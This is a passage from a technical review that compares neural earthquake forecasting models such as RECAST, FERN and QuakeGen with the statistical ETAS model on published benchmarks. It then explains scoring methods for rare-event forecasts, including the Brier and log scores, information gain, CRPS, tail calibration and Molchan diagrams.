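2. From the hidden state, the network calculates a probability distribution for the waiting time until the next earthquake. RECAST uses a weighted mixture of Weibull distributions, a flexible family in which the rate can fall, stay level or rise as time passes. With a shape parameter of 0.5, for example, the rate halves each time the wait becomes four times as long.
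3. The distribution gives the rate. If $\tau$ is the time since the last earthquake, $f(\tau)$ is the probability density of the waiting time and $F(\tau)$ is the probability that the next earthquake would have come by now, then

$$\lambda(\tau) = \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

4. A training program adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the log-likelihood of the training catalogue:

$$\log L = \sum_i \log \lambda(t_i) - \int \lambda(t)\,dt$$

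The sum is larger when the model gives a high rate at the times $t_i$ when earthquakes happened. The integral is the total number of earthquakes the model predicts, and subtracting it prevents a model from scoring well just by raising the rate everywhere.

5. To forecast the next day, a program simulates it many times, as with ETAS, by drawing one earthquake after another at random from the model and adding each to the history.

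Seismologists can fit ETAS by the same log-likelihood, so the two models differ in the first three steps. In ETAS, an earthquake can only raise the rate, whereas a network can learn that some patterns lower it. A network can also learn a decay that differs from Omori's law, if the data contain one. But the network has to learn from data what seismologists built into ETAS from decades of observation, and it may lose information about an important earthquake from long ago.

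The two designs also require different amounts of computation. To calculate the likelihood of a catalogue of 100,000 earthquakes, ETAS processes about five billion pairs of earthquakes, while RECAST updates its hidden state 100,000 times.

### RECAST

Dascher-Cousineau first tested RECAST on earthquake catalogues simulated with ETAS. No model can beat ETAS on average on these catalogues, because ETAS produced the data. RECAST came close to ETAS in most of them, so the network can learn the usual pattern of aftershocks without having it built in.

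The test on real data used a detailed catalogue of the San Jacinto fault zone in southern California. According to *Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* (2023), a project report from the Statewide California Earthquake Center (SCEC), the team trained RECAST and a time-only version of ETAS on longer and longer stretches of the catalogue and scored both on a separate test period. RECAST had the higher log-likelihood once the training and validation data exceeded about 10,000 earthquakes. The team took more care than many do, training the network from five random starting points and calculating 95% confidence intervals by resampling.

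The gain was small. UC Santa Cruz's announcement says that RECAST did "slightly better" than ETAS, and Stockman and colleagues describe the improvement as moderate. Neither model used earthquake locations, so the test does not show whether RECAST could replace the ETAS versions that agencies use to make maps.

### FERN, the neural encoder

FERN (Forecasting Earthquake Rates with Neural networks) forecasts location. Zlydenko and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, built it from three networks called encoders. The first is the most like ETAS because it adds up a contribution from each recent earthquake, but it calculates those contributions with a network instead of a fixed formula. The second takes counts of past earthquakes at many distances and over periods from minutes to years. The third learns what is typical of each map cell, much like a background rate. A fourth network turns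 the three outputs into an earthquake rate.

The data came from the Japan Meteorological Agency's catalogue for three regions off northern Japan. The team trained on 1979–1995, used 1996–2003 to choose between versions, and tested on 2004 to early 2011. Their baseline was an ETAS model fitted to the same periods and regions. They also built FERN+, which takes in earthquakes so small that the catalogue misses some of them. It uses these only as input, and all three models forecast the same larger earthquakes. The table gives the information gain per earthquake in the test years.

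| Region | ETAS | FERN | FERN+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.278 | 2.308 | 2.395 |
| B | 2.616 | 2.573 | 2.749 |
| C | 1.395 | 1.717 | 1.803 |

The abstract reports an improvement of more than 4%, a percentage that is hard to interpret because information gain is measured relative to a reference model. In region A, FERN+ scores 0.117 higher than ETAS, or 5% of 2.278, but the same difference would be a smaller percentage if the reference model were worse. The absolute improvement, which Zlydenko and colleagues put at about 0.1 bits per earthquake, is more useful. It is roughly equivalent to giving each earthquake that happened a 7% higher probability.

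Given the same data as ETAS, FERN was slightly better in region A and slightly worse in region B. Most of the consistent gain therefore came from the small earthquakes, which ETAS was not given. In region C, however, FERN was well ahead even without them. ETAS scored a little higher than FERN there on the training years (1.877 against 1.807), but its score fell much further than FERN's on the test years. Seismic activity in the region may have changed in a way that FERN handled better, or the ETAS fit may have been poor. The team gives no error ranges, so the difference could also be due to chance.

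A second test measured how well the models predicted which map cells would have an earthquake in the next 24 hours. The area under the curve was 0.79 for FERN+ and 0.80 for ETAS in region A, 0.92 and 0.90 in region B, and 0.94 and 0.91 in region C. Neither test covers the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, because the test period ends just before it.

### What was wrong with the Japanese benchmark

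Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile been comparing neural point processes on another Japanese dataset, which Chen, Amos and Nickel introduced in 2021. It covers 1990 to 2020 and comes from the USGS's global catalogue. Stockman and colleagues found four faults in the dataset.

- Chen and colleagues removed November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier. This took out the Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, and most of the aftershocks that a forecaster would have most wanted to know about.
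- They cut the rest into month-long segments and assigned these alternately to training, validation and testing. If a large earthquake strikes in a test segment, its aftershocks continue into a later training segment, so the model has already learned from the consequences of the event it is being tested on.
- The catalogue includes earthquakes down to magnitude 2.5 at first, but only those above 4.0 from 2009, because the USGS changed its policy on collecting global data.
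- The baselines were another neural model and a relative of ETAS that ignores location. Later papers that used the dataset also left out a version of ETAS with both time and place.

To measure the effect of the first two faults, Stockman and colleagues restored the missing months and split the data chronologically. The information gains of three neural models over a constant-rate Poisson process fell from 11.3–12.2 per earthquake to 2.0–3.0. These gains are logarithms, so one model's original gain of 11.77 means that it gave the earthquakes that happened about 130,000 times the probability density that the Poisson process did. Its corrected gain of 2.95 means about 19 times. Because the split and the set of earthquakes both changed, the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from leakage alone.

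ETAS still forecast locations best on the corrected data, but one neural model did marginally better on timing. Stockman and colleagues attribute that lead to the change in the catalogue, which included small earthquakes in the years used to train ETAS but none below magnitude 4.0 in the test years. They advise against using the dataset at all.

### EarthquakeNPP's data and models

The replacement uses Californian catalogues. Some are the kind agencies already use for forecasting, while others contain many more small earthquakes, which might help a flexible model. The training column includes the validation data.

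| Catalogue | Area | Smallest magnitude | Training earthquakes | Test earthquakes | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComCat | California | 2.5 | 79,037 | 23,059 | 2007 to January 2020 |
| SCEDC | Southern California | 2.0 | 128,265 | 14,351 | 2014–2019 |
| SCEDC | Southern California | 2.5 | 43,221 | 5,466 | 2014–2019 |
| SCEDC | Southern California | 3.0 | 12,426 | 2,065 | 2014–2019 |
| White | San Jacinto fault zone | 0.6 | 38,556 | 26,914 | 2017–2020 |
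| QTM | San Jacinto fault zone | 1.0 | 18,664 | 4,837 | 2016–2017 |
| QTM | Salton Sea | 1.0 | 44,042 | 4,393 | 2016–2017 |

Stockman and colleagues chose five neural models whose developers had reported good results on earthquakes without comparing them with ETAS. Three of them give a probability for any time and place:

- NSTPP, Chen and colleagues' own model, gradually reshapes a simple probability map into a complicated one.
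- DeepSTPP builds the rate from recent earthquakes, as ETAS does, but a network controls how they influence it.
- AutoSTPP learns the integral of the rate and differentiates it to get the rate itself, which avoids a slow numerical calculation.

The other two, DSTPP and SMASH, only generate examples of future earthquakes. Both start from random noise and turn it step by step into a time and place.

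The benchmark evaluates models by likelihood and by simulation, but none of the five neural models could be evaluated both ways. DSTPP and SMASH have no likelihood to calculate, and the other three are too slow to simulate thousands of times for every day of the test.

### How the five models did

The likelihood test scores timing and location separately. ETAS had the best timing scores overall, but often by small margins, and some neural models scored slightly higher on some catalogues. ETAS also beat all three neural models on location in every catalogue.

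The neural models did worst after large earthquakes, when forecasts matter most. Their scores relative to ETAS fell sharply after the two largest in the ComCat test period, the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010 and the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019. They did better in quiet periods, when the true background rate drifts but ETAS assumes it is constant. DeepSTPP also beat ETAS on the timing of a 2017 swarm near the Salton Sea, a burst of earthquakes without a dominant mainshock. ETAS is known to handle swarms badly.

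For the second evaluation, Stockman and colleagues used tests from the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which evaluates earthquake forecasts under common rules. At the start of every test day, each model ran 10,000 simulations of the next 24 hours. A model passed the number test for that day if the actual number of earthquakes was within the plausible range from its simulations. The location test works similarly. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days. The table shows the percentage of days on which each model passed.

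| Catalogue | Number: ETAS | Number: SMASH | Number: DSTPP | Location: ETAS | Location: SMASH | Location: DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComCat | 95.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 68.6 | 88.6 |
| SCEDC | 92.6 | 69.6 | 27.4 | 88.3 | 51.1 | 6.1 |
| QTM, San Jacinto | 95.4 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 91.7 | 55.6 | 85.7 |
| QTM, Salton Sea | 93.6 | 75.8 | 87.7 | 90.9 | 53.6 | 88.8 |
| White | 88.3 | 69.3 | 0.5 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 30.9 |

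ETAS has the highest pass rate in every row. Stockman and colleagues say it also has the lowest values of a second measure, which compares forecasts with outcomes over the whole range of probabilities, not just at the extremes, but some of their own figures contradict this. On the number test, DSTPP has a lower (better) value than ETAS for ComCat (0.116 against 0.222) and for both QTM catalogues. DSTPP was therefore better calibrated overall in those cases, although the real count fell outside its plausible range more often than it did for ETAS. All three models forecast too few earthquakes on the busiest days.

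### How far the result reaches

In the EarthquakeNPP benchmark, ETAS has more information than the five neural models. It uses the magnitude of every earlier earthquake, while the neural models use no magnitudes. A model that treats a magnitude 7 earthquake the same as a magnitude 3 will forecast poorly after a magnitude 7. DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP also use only the last 20 earthquakes, which can span just a few minutes in a busy sequence. The benchmark therefore shows that these five models are not ready to replace ETAS, but it doesn't show that neural networks in general can't outperform it. It did not test RECAST or FERN, both of which use magnitudes.

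In another respect the comparison put ETAS at a disadvantage, because this version has one constant background rate for the whole region. A version whose background rate varied across the region would probably have scored higher on location, where ETAS already led. Stockman and colleagues fitted ETAS to the validation years as well as the training years, but its scores barely changed when they left the validation years out.

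Adding magnitudes helps, but less than one might expect. Werner, Stockman and colleagues, who developed the benchmark, gave DeepSTPP magnitudes and a longer history and tested it on a Chinese catalogue in *Benchmarking and Adapting Neural Point Processes for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2025). Forecasts of immediate aftershocks improved, but the model's limited memory restricted the gain. The paper also reports preliminary results for the Ridgecrest and Puerto Rico sequences, in which likelihood-based neural models were slightly better on timing than the USGS's official forecasts.

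Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Zhang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence*, joined ETAS to a neural network that takes a series of maps as input. They reported that the combination outperformed either part alone at forecasting the number, size and location of earthquakes. Stockman and colleagues recommend hybrids that keep the established laws and use a network to learn the rest.

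### QuakeGen's global test

The most ambitious recent alternative to point processes is QuakeGen, presented in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026). QuakeGen is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It produces a whole map at once, with the number of earthquakes and the largest magnitude in each cell, rather than forecasting one earthquake after another. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over 250 steps, guided by maps of recent earthquakes. Different starting noise gives a different map, and the forecast is the average of 50 or 100 maps.

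Zhu tested QuakeGen on two tasks. For the global task, QuakeGen was trained on 2,046 aftershock sequences from 1990–2023 and forecast 80 from 2024–2025. The baseline was the USGS aftershock model, not ETAS, because ETAS has no standard global parameters. Both models used the aftershocks from the first 1.6 hours. QuakeGen was clearly better at forecasting location. Its median information gain per earthquake over a uniform map was 3.65 for the first three hours, compared with 2.23 for the USGS model, and 1.64 compared with 0.99 for the first 30 days. QuakeGen reproduces the way real aftershocks line up along the fault, while the USGS model spreads its forecast equally in all directions around each observed earthquake.

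Part of this lead is probably an artefact, because the forecast window begins at the mainshock and so includes the 1.6 hours of aftershocks already in QuakeGen's input. Under Omori's law, with $p=1$ and the USGS's usual value of $c$, about 75% of the aftershocks in the first three hours occur in those 1.6 hours. QuakeGen can copy them onto its map almost cell by cell, whereas the USGS model can only blur them. In the 30-day window, only about 21% of the aftershocks occur in those 1.6 hours, so the lead there is more convincing.

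Zhu also dropped sequences with fewer than 100 aftershocks. A forecaster could not do this in the first hours, when nobody knows the final number. The selection favours a network trained only on productive sequences over a model whose starting assumptions describe typical ones. This may partly explain why the USGS model forecast only 63% of the observed number of aftershocks over 30 days in the median case, but it does not explain why QuakeGen's maps were better. For the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake of 2025, the largest in the test, QuakeGen also forecast too few aftershocks and missed part of the rupture's length.

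### Whether QuakeGen overturns the benchmark

For the regional task, Zhu trained one QuakeGen model on the QTM catalogue for 2009–2015 and tested it on the EarthquakeNPP benchmark's Salton Sea and San Jacinto areas for 2016–2017. The baseline was ETAS with the parameters that Stockman and colleagues had fitted for each area. The table gives the median scores. Higher scores are better for timing and location, and the ideal value in the last column is 1.

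| Forecast length | Model | Timing | Location | Forecast number ÷ observed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | QuakeGen | 0.38 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| 1 day | ETAS | 0.27 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| 7 days | QuakeGen | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| 7 days | ETAS | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.63 |

QuakeGen leads throughout, though Zhu claims only that it "matches" ETAS. Zhu is right to be cautious, because this ETAS forecast is weaker than the benchmark's, despite having the same parameters. Zhu calculated it only from earthquakes before the forecast began, so it leaves out the aftershocks of any earthquake during the forecast period, and it misses more of them as the period gets longer. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) had already made this point. The benchmark's simulations include these aftershocks.

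By a rough calculation, the omission could account for about a fifth of the gap for one-day forecasts and three-fifths for seven-day forecasts. If a forecast predicts a fraction $r$ of the observed number of earthquakes, correcting its total raises the timing score by $r-1-\ln r$ per earthquake, which is 0.02 for $r=0.80$ and 0.09 for $r=0.63$. The rest of the gap may be a real advantage, but a more exact estimate isn't possible from medians over many days.

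The location scores have a different problem, because QuakeGen receives a map of where earthquakes happened during the training years, while ETAS uses a uniform background rate. An ETAS version with a background map would have similar information, but nobody has yet compared it with QuakeGen on this task.

In another experiment, Zhu compared QuakeGen with a fully simulated ETAS on eight sequences from the same two areas. The global QuakeGen model only matched ETAS. Even this result may overstate QuakeGen's skill, because the sequences date from 2010–2016, which falls within its training years. It was not trained on the QTM catalogue, but the standard catalogue it was trained on probably included some of the same earthquakes. ETAS had a similar advantage for the six sequences before 2016, but not for the other two.

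QuakeGen therefore does not overturn the benchmark's finding. Its lead is on daily and weekly map forecasts, and Zhu did not run either of the benchmark's own evaluations. The two areas also had no very large earthquake during the test years, and the other neural models fell behind on large earthquakes. But QuakeGen is the first neural model to match or beat ETAS on the benchmark's data for both timing and location, so it is worth testing against a fully simulated ETAS with a background map.

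### Speed and other kinds of data

A network that forecasts only as well as ETAS may still be worth using if it is faster. FERN produces a short-term forecast in about one second, while Zlydenko and colleagues' ETAS takes about ten hours, because FERN calculates the expected numbers of earthquakes directly and ETAS simulates 100,000 catalogues. In EarthquakeNPP, DeepSTPP took 16 minutes to train on ComCat, compared with nine hours for ETAS. The networks ran on powerful graphics processors and the ETAS program did not use parallel computing, so part of the difference comes from the hardware and software.

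Some networks are slow. NSTPP took more than three days to train on ComCat. SMASH typically needed nearly four minutes to simulate one day 100 times, while ETAS needed about a minute and a half. The three networks that were too slow to simulate could not produce an ordinary daily forecast, regardless of their likelihood scores.

Networks can also take in new kinds of data more easily than ETAS. Dascher-Cousineau, Shchur and Brodsky (2021) point out in *Towards Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* that ETAS needs a new formula for each additional input, whereas a neural point process can accept one without a redesign. Zhu suggests adding maps of known faults, satellite measurements of ground movement, and the volume of fluid injected into wells. Emily Brodsky, a co-developer of RECAST, hopes to use the continuous record of ground motion without first sorting it into earthquakes. One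 network could also learn from several well-recorded regions and then forecast for a region with little data.

The clearest evidence so far that extra data help comes from FERN+, which uses small earthquakes as additional input. ETAS might gain from them too, but Zhu notes that more detailed catalogues have brought only limited gains to the older statistical models. If this holds in Japan, the ability to use small earthquakes is an advantage of the network. To test this, researchers would need to give the same small earthquakes to a version of ETAS designed for incomplete catalogues, and score both models on a period that includes an earthquake like Tohoku.

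## Scoring forecasts of events that seldom happen

The comparisons so far relied on several scores, including AUC for the aftershock network and information gain for the neural point processes. When events are rare, a forecast can look much better on one score than on another. Nearly all the cases are places and days without an event, and a model can score very well just by getting those right.

### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

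Suppose a test covers a million cell-days (one map cell for one day each), and 1,000 of them have an earthquake of the target size. A classifier flags 99% of the cell-days with such an earthquake and 1% of those without one.

| | Earthquake | No earthquake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |

Suppose a classifier raises an alarm for 99% of the cell-days (one grid cell on one day) with an earthquake and 1% of those without. If one cell-day in 1,000 has an earthquake, there are about ten false alarms for every correct one, so only 9% of the alarms are right. If earthquakes were ten times rarer, the same classifier would be right in only 1% of its alarms.

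Accuracy, the share of cell-days classified correctly, does not show this. It is 99.0% for the classifier and 99.9% for a program that never raises an alarm.

The classifier's AUC is 0.99, and it would still be 0.99 if earthquakes were ten times rarer, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. Halving every probability would not change it either, because AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. Enlarging the map can raise the AUC. If the developers add a million cell-days from an area with no earthquakes and no alarms, the share of empty cell-days wrongly flagged falls to 0.5% and the AUC rises, although the forecasts for the original area are the same.

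Alarms that are right 9% of the time can still be useful, because 9% is 90 times the base rate. That may justify checking emergency supplies but not evacuating a city. Readers can judge what the alarms justify only if the developers report the share of alarms that were right and the share of events missed, at a stated threshold. "False-alarm rate" usually means the share of empty cell-days wrongly flagged, which is 1% here, but Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, use it for the share of alarms that fail, which is 91%.

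### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Two common scores use the probabilities themselves. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{Brier} = (p-x)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } x=1 \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } x=0 \end{cases}$$

Lower Brier and log scores are better, though some authors reverse the sign. A forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Its log scores are 1.61 and 0.22.

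The two scores treat small probabilities very differently. In the next table, the true probability is 0.001 in each of a million cell-days, and each forecaster gives a single probability for all of them. The figures show how much each forecaster's expected total penalty exceeds that of a forecaster who gives the true probability.

| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
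| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 1,400 |
| 0.001 (true) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 310 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 81 | 6,700 |

The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. On average, it therefore penalizes a forecast of zero as much as a forecast of double the true probability, and less than a forecast of triple. For a million forecasts of an earthquake with a true probability of 0.1% each, the expected total penalty is 1,000 for forecasting zero and 999 for forecasting the true probability, a difference of 0.1%. The log score depends on relative error, and it gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if an earthquake happens.

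In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) chose a probability of 0.001 for a similar comparison because it is close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the disaster there. They suggest the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an alarm system, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

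### What "proper" guarantees

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Many natural-looking scores, such as the absolute error $|p-x|$, are not proper. If the true probability is $q$, the expected absolute error is $q + p(1-2q)$, which is smallest at $p=0$ whenever $q$ is below one half. A forecaster judged by absolute error therefore does best by assigning every rare event a probability of zero.

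In some past experiments, CSEP ranked earthquake models by the parimutuel gambling score, an improper score that treats each forecast as a bet against the others. If a model forecasts probability $p$ and the average of the competing forecasts, including its own, is $\bar p$, the model scores $p/\bar p - 1$ if the event happens and $(1-p)/(1-\bar p) - 1$ if it does not. Higher is better. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and each model is compared only with a reference forecast of 0.004. A forecast of 0.001 then scores 0.00090 on average, while a forecast of zero scores 0.00100.

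Serafini and colleagues calculated how often the score would pick the wrong forecast in a test with 10,000 cells. They compared the true forecast with one that was three times too low, using a reference five times too high, and declared a winner only if the difference was statistically clear. The score had a 33% chance of picking the forecast that was too low and a less than 0.01% chance of picking the true one. It is proper only when exactly two models compete directly.

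On average, the true probabilities get the best proper score, but when there are few events, a worse forecast can score better by luck. The average result is guaranteed only if all the cases are scored, because selecting them by their outcome can also make a worse forecast look better. And since no real model gives the true probabilities, two proper scores can rank the same two models differently.

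In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) compared five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the coming week, for 8,993 map cells in and around Italy from 2005 to 2020. Which model did best depended on the score. An ETAS model called LM had the lowest squared error, but a weighted average of three models, called LRWA, had the lowest Poisson score, which is $x - y\ln x$ for a forecast of $x$ earthquakes when $y$ occur.

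A precaution that costs €10,000 and saves €10 million per earthquake is worth taking if the expected number of earthquakes is above 0.001, the ratio of cost to benefit. This threshold differs between users. Brehmer and colleagues show that every proper score for an expected number is a weighted sum of the losses that users with different thresholds would suffer by relying on the forecast. Squared error gives all thresholds equal weight. The Poisson score weights each threshold $\theta$ by $1/\theta$, so low thresholds count most. LM did best at high thresholds, but expected numbers in a single cell are almost always tiny and decisions about earthquakes usually depend on low thresholds, so the Poisson score is the better choice here.

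### Information gain per earthquake

Seismologists usually report the difference between two Poisson scores as an information gain. If models A and B forecast $\lambda^A_i$ and $\lambda^B_i$ earthquakes in cell $i$, and $y_i$ occur, the gain of A over B is

$$IG = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_i y_i \ln\frac{\lambda^A_i}{\lambda^B_i} - (\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of earthquakes that occurred and $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ are the total numbers forecast. Suppose ten earthquakes occur, both models forecast ten in total, and A forecast twice as many as B in each cell that had one. The gain is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 per earthquake. If A had simply doubled B's forecast everywhere, it would have forecast 20 earthquakes, and the gain would be $0.69 - 1 = -0.31$. Dividing the gain by 0.69 converts it to bits.

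In the Italian test, LM scored 0.25 higher per earthquake than another ETAS model and 0.93 higher than a model based on an older method for aftershocks. If the models forecast similar total numbers of earthquakes, LM gave the average earthquake about 1.3 times as much probability as the first model did and about 2.5 times as much as the second.

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which real earthquake counts do not follow because earthquakes cluster. Brehmer and colleagues prove that the formula is still valid for comparing expected numbers of earthquakes. But the gain depends only on those numbers, so it cannot distinguish between models that have the same expected numbers but give very different probabilities of an unusually busy week.

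### When a few cases decide the result

A drawback of the log score is that a single surprise can outweigh thousands of ordinary cases. An earthquake adds 6.9 points to the penalty if its forecast probability was 0.001, and 20.7 points if it was one in a billion.

In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, the neural network beat the linear model with a separate average level for each cell by 3.4%. The lead was not statistically significant, and all of it came from one of the 4,420 cell-weeks in the test. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7% worse. The cell had no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's forecast there fell to the lowest value the program allowed, $10^{-9}$. Two such earthquakes then occurred in one week of April 2020. They added 81.7 to the linear model's deviance, which is twice the shortfall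 in log-likelihood compared with a perfect forecast.

A heavy penalty was reasonable for the linear model's forecast of one in a billion. But the size of the penalty depended on an arbitrary lower limit in the program (a limit of $10^{-6}$ would have made the penalty 54), and the penalty shows only that the linear model handled an empty cell badly. Researchers can avoid the problem by mixing a small background rate into every forecast before the test starts. They should also report how much of the total comes from the largest single contribution.

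Conversely, many small gains can outweigh a few important losses in an average score. Suppose a new model scores 0.01 better than the baseline on each of 990 quiet days and 0.9 worse on each of ten days during a major aftershock sequence. Its total gain of 9.9 exceeds its total loss of 9.0, so it scores better overall, although it was worse on every day when people needed the forecast. The neural models that Stockman and colleagues tested had a similar weakness after large earthquakes.

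It therefore makes sense to score active periods separately, but it is fairer to define them using only what forecasters knew when they issued the forecast, such as whether a magnitude 6 earthquake had struck in the past month. Defining them by what happened afterwards favours models that forecast high numbers. In the Italian test, LM generally had the worst score in weeks without an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more, and often the best in weeks with one. Because it forecast the highest numbers of the five models, this pattern doesn't show that it is better at recognising dangerous weeks.

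### Scoring a temperature or rainfall forecast

Weather forecasts often concern a quantity such as temperature, for which an ensemble gives a whole distribution. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, give it in two equivalent forms:

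$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(o_z-F(z)\big)^2\,dz = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|}{2}$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the observed value. $o_z$ is 1 if the observed value is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the Brier scores for every threshold $z$. In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and the score is their average distance from the observation minus half their average distance from each other. If the forecast is a single value, the score is the absolute error.

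The threshold-weighted CRPS concentrates on extremes by including only thresholds of at least $t$:

$$\text{twCRPS} = \int_{t}^{\infty}\big(o_z-F(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

To calculate it from an ensemble, one raises every value below $t$ to $t$, in both the forecast and the observation, and then applies the ordinary formula. The table shows this calculation for two ensembles of two members each, with a threshold of 35 °C. Lower scores are better.

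| Ensemble members | CRPS, 36 °C observed | twCRPS, 36 °C observed | CRPS, 31 °C observed | twCRPS, 31 °C observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 34 °C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 and 38 °C | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |

The ensemble with a member at 38 °C scores better on the hot day, but on the mild day the threshold-weighted score still penalises it for a heatwave that did not happen. This penalty for exaggerating keeps the score proper, and a test that counted only hot days would remove it. Real ensembles have more members, and their sizes can differ. Wessel and colleagues compare ensembles of 50 to 64 members, so they use versions of these scores that correct for ensemble size.

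### Calibration in the tail

A good score reflects both how informative the forecasts are and how far users can trust the stated probabilities. A model's forecasts can become more informative while its probabilities become less reliable, so calibration needs a separate check. The usual check groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares them with how often the event occurred. Among cases with a forecast of 30%, the event should occur about 30% of the time.

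This check says little about extremes, because ordinary cases dominate it. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that a forecast can pass the standard checks and still be unreliable for extremes. They define tail calibration by two conditions that should hold ever more closely as the threshold $t$ rises. One concerns how often the threshold is exceeded:

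$$\frac{\text{number of times the outcome exceeded } t}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding } t} \to 1$$

If 200 forecasts each give a 2% chance of a record, about four records should follow. The other condition concerns how far the outcome goes beyond the threshold. For an outcome $Y$ above $t$, the value

$$F_t(Y) = \frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, if the forecasts imply that half of all temperatures above 35 °C will stay below 36 °C, about half of them should.

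Neither condition is enough alone. A model that always gives half the true probability of exceeding $t$ can still correctly forecast the size of the excess. A model can also forecast the right number of extremes overall but assign high probabilities to the wrong days, so that the actual extremes far exceed its forecasts for the days when they occur.

Wessel and colleagues checked both conditions for heat over land in 2022. Record temperatures occurred 1.48 times as often as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had forecast three days ahead. A standard statistical correction improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by 14%, but it overcorrected. Records then occurred only 0.72 times as often as forecast, so anyone who relied on the corrected probabilities would have prepared for too many.

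A model can forecast the total number of earthquakes well and still underestimate how often several occur close together. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* reports a 144-week test in Central Asia in which a simple ETAS model forecast 124 earthquakes and 121 occurred. But the model expected only 0.72 cell-weeks (one map cell for one week) with three or more earthquakes, and there were six. Resampling whole weeks gives a range of about 2 to 12 for the observed count, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but the model clearly expected too few. It turned each expected number of earthquakes into probabilities with the Poisson distribution, which ignores the aftershocks that an earthquake triggers later in the same week. Adding a parameter that lets the counts vary more widely raised the expected number of these cell-weeks to 4.45.

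No score can replace these checks. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and they show that using several scores together does not help. This is because a forecast can match the truth everywhere except at values so extreme and improbable that its expected score is almost unchanged. Threshold-weighted scores have the same limitation. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) proposes reducing tail miscalibration during training by adding a penalty for it to the score that the model minimises.

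### Scoring earthquake alarms

Some methods give no probabilities and only declare an alarm for a certain area and period. Seismologists score these with a Molchan diagram, which plots the share of earthquakes missed, $n$, against the share of space-time under alarm, $\tau$. A method with no alarms has $n=1$ and $\tau=0$, and a permanent alarm everywhere has $n=0$ and $\tau=1$. Random alarms should fall on the straight line between these points, where $n+\tau=1$. The skill of a method is its distance below the line:

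$$H = 1-(n+\tau)$$

The difficulty is measuring $\tau$. Suppose a region has ten cells of equal area, and 91% of the earthquakes occur in one of them. A permanent alarm in that cell covers 10% of the area and misses 9% of the earthquakes, so $H$ is 0.81. Yet the alarm contains no information beyond a map of past earthquakes. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, proves that the diagonal represents random guessing only if each cell is weighted by its long-run rate of earthquakes. With that weighting, $\tau$ for this alarm is 0.91 and $H$ is zero.

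The same condition applies to the area skill score, which is the area above the curve produced by varying a method's alarm threshold. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) gives a score of 0.5 for random guessing, but a map of past earthquakes would score well above that if all cells were weighted equally.

A good map of past earthquakes is hard to beat as a reference forecast. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, used a smoothed map of this kind and found that neither a pattern-recognition method nor the official US hazard map gave a significant gain over it. But the reference rate is itself an estimate, and for the largest earthquakes it is based on few events. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, show how to carry the uncertainty in that rate into the result.

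A map still leaves out clustering in time. Luen and Stark showed why this matters with a deliberately naive rule. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more anywhere in the world, it predicts another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days. The rule correctly predicted 85 of the 2,013 earthquakes of that size from 2000 to 2004, not counting any that followed a larger one nearby. To see how many it would predict by chance, they kept the alarms and the earthquakes' locations fixed and shuffled the earthquakes' times. The rule predicted at most 48 in any of 1,000 shuffles.

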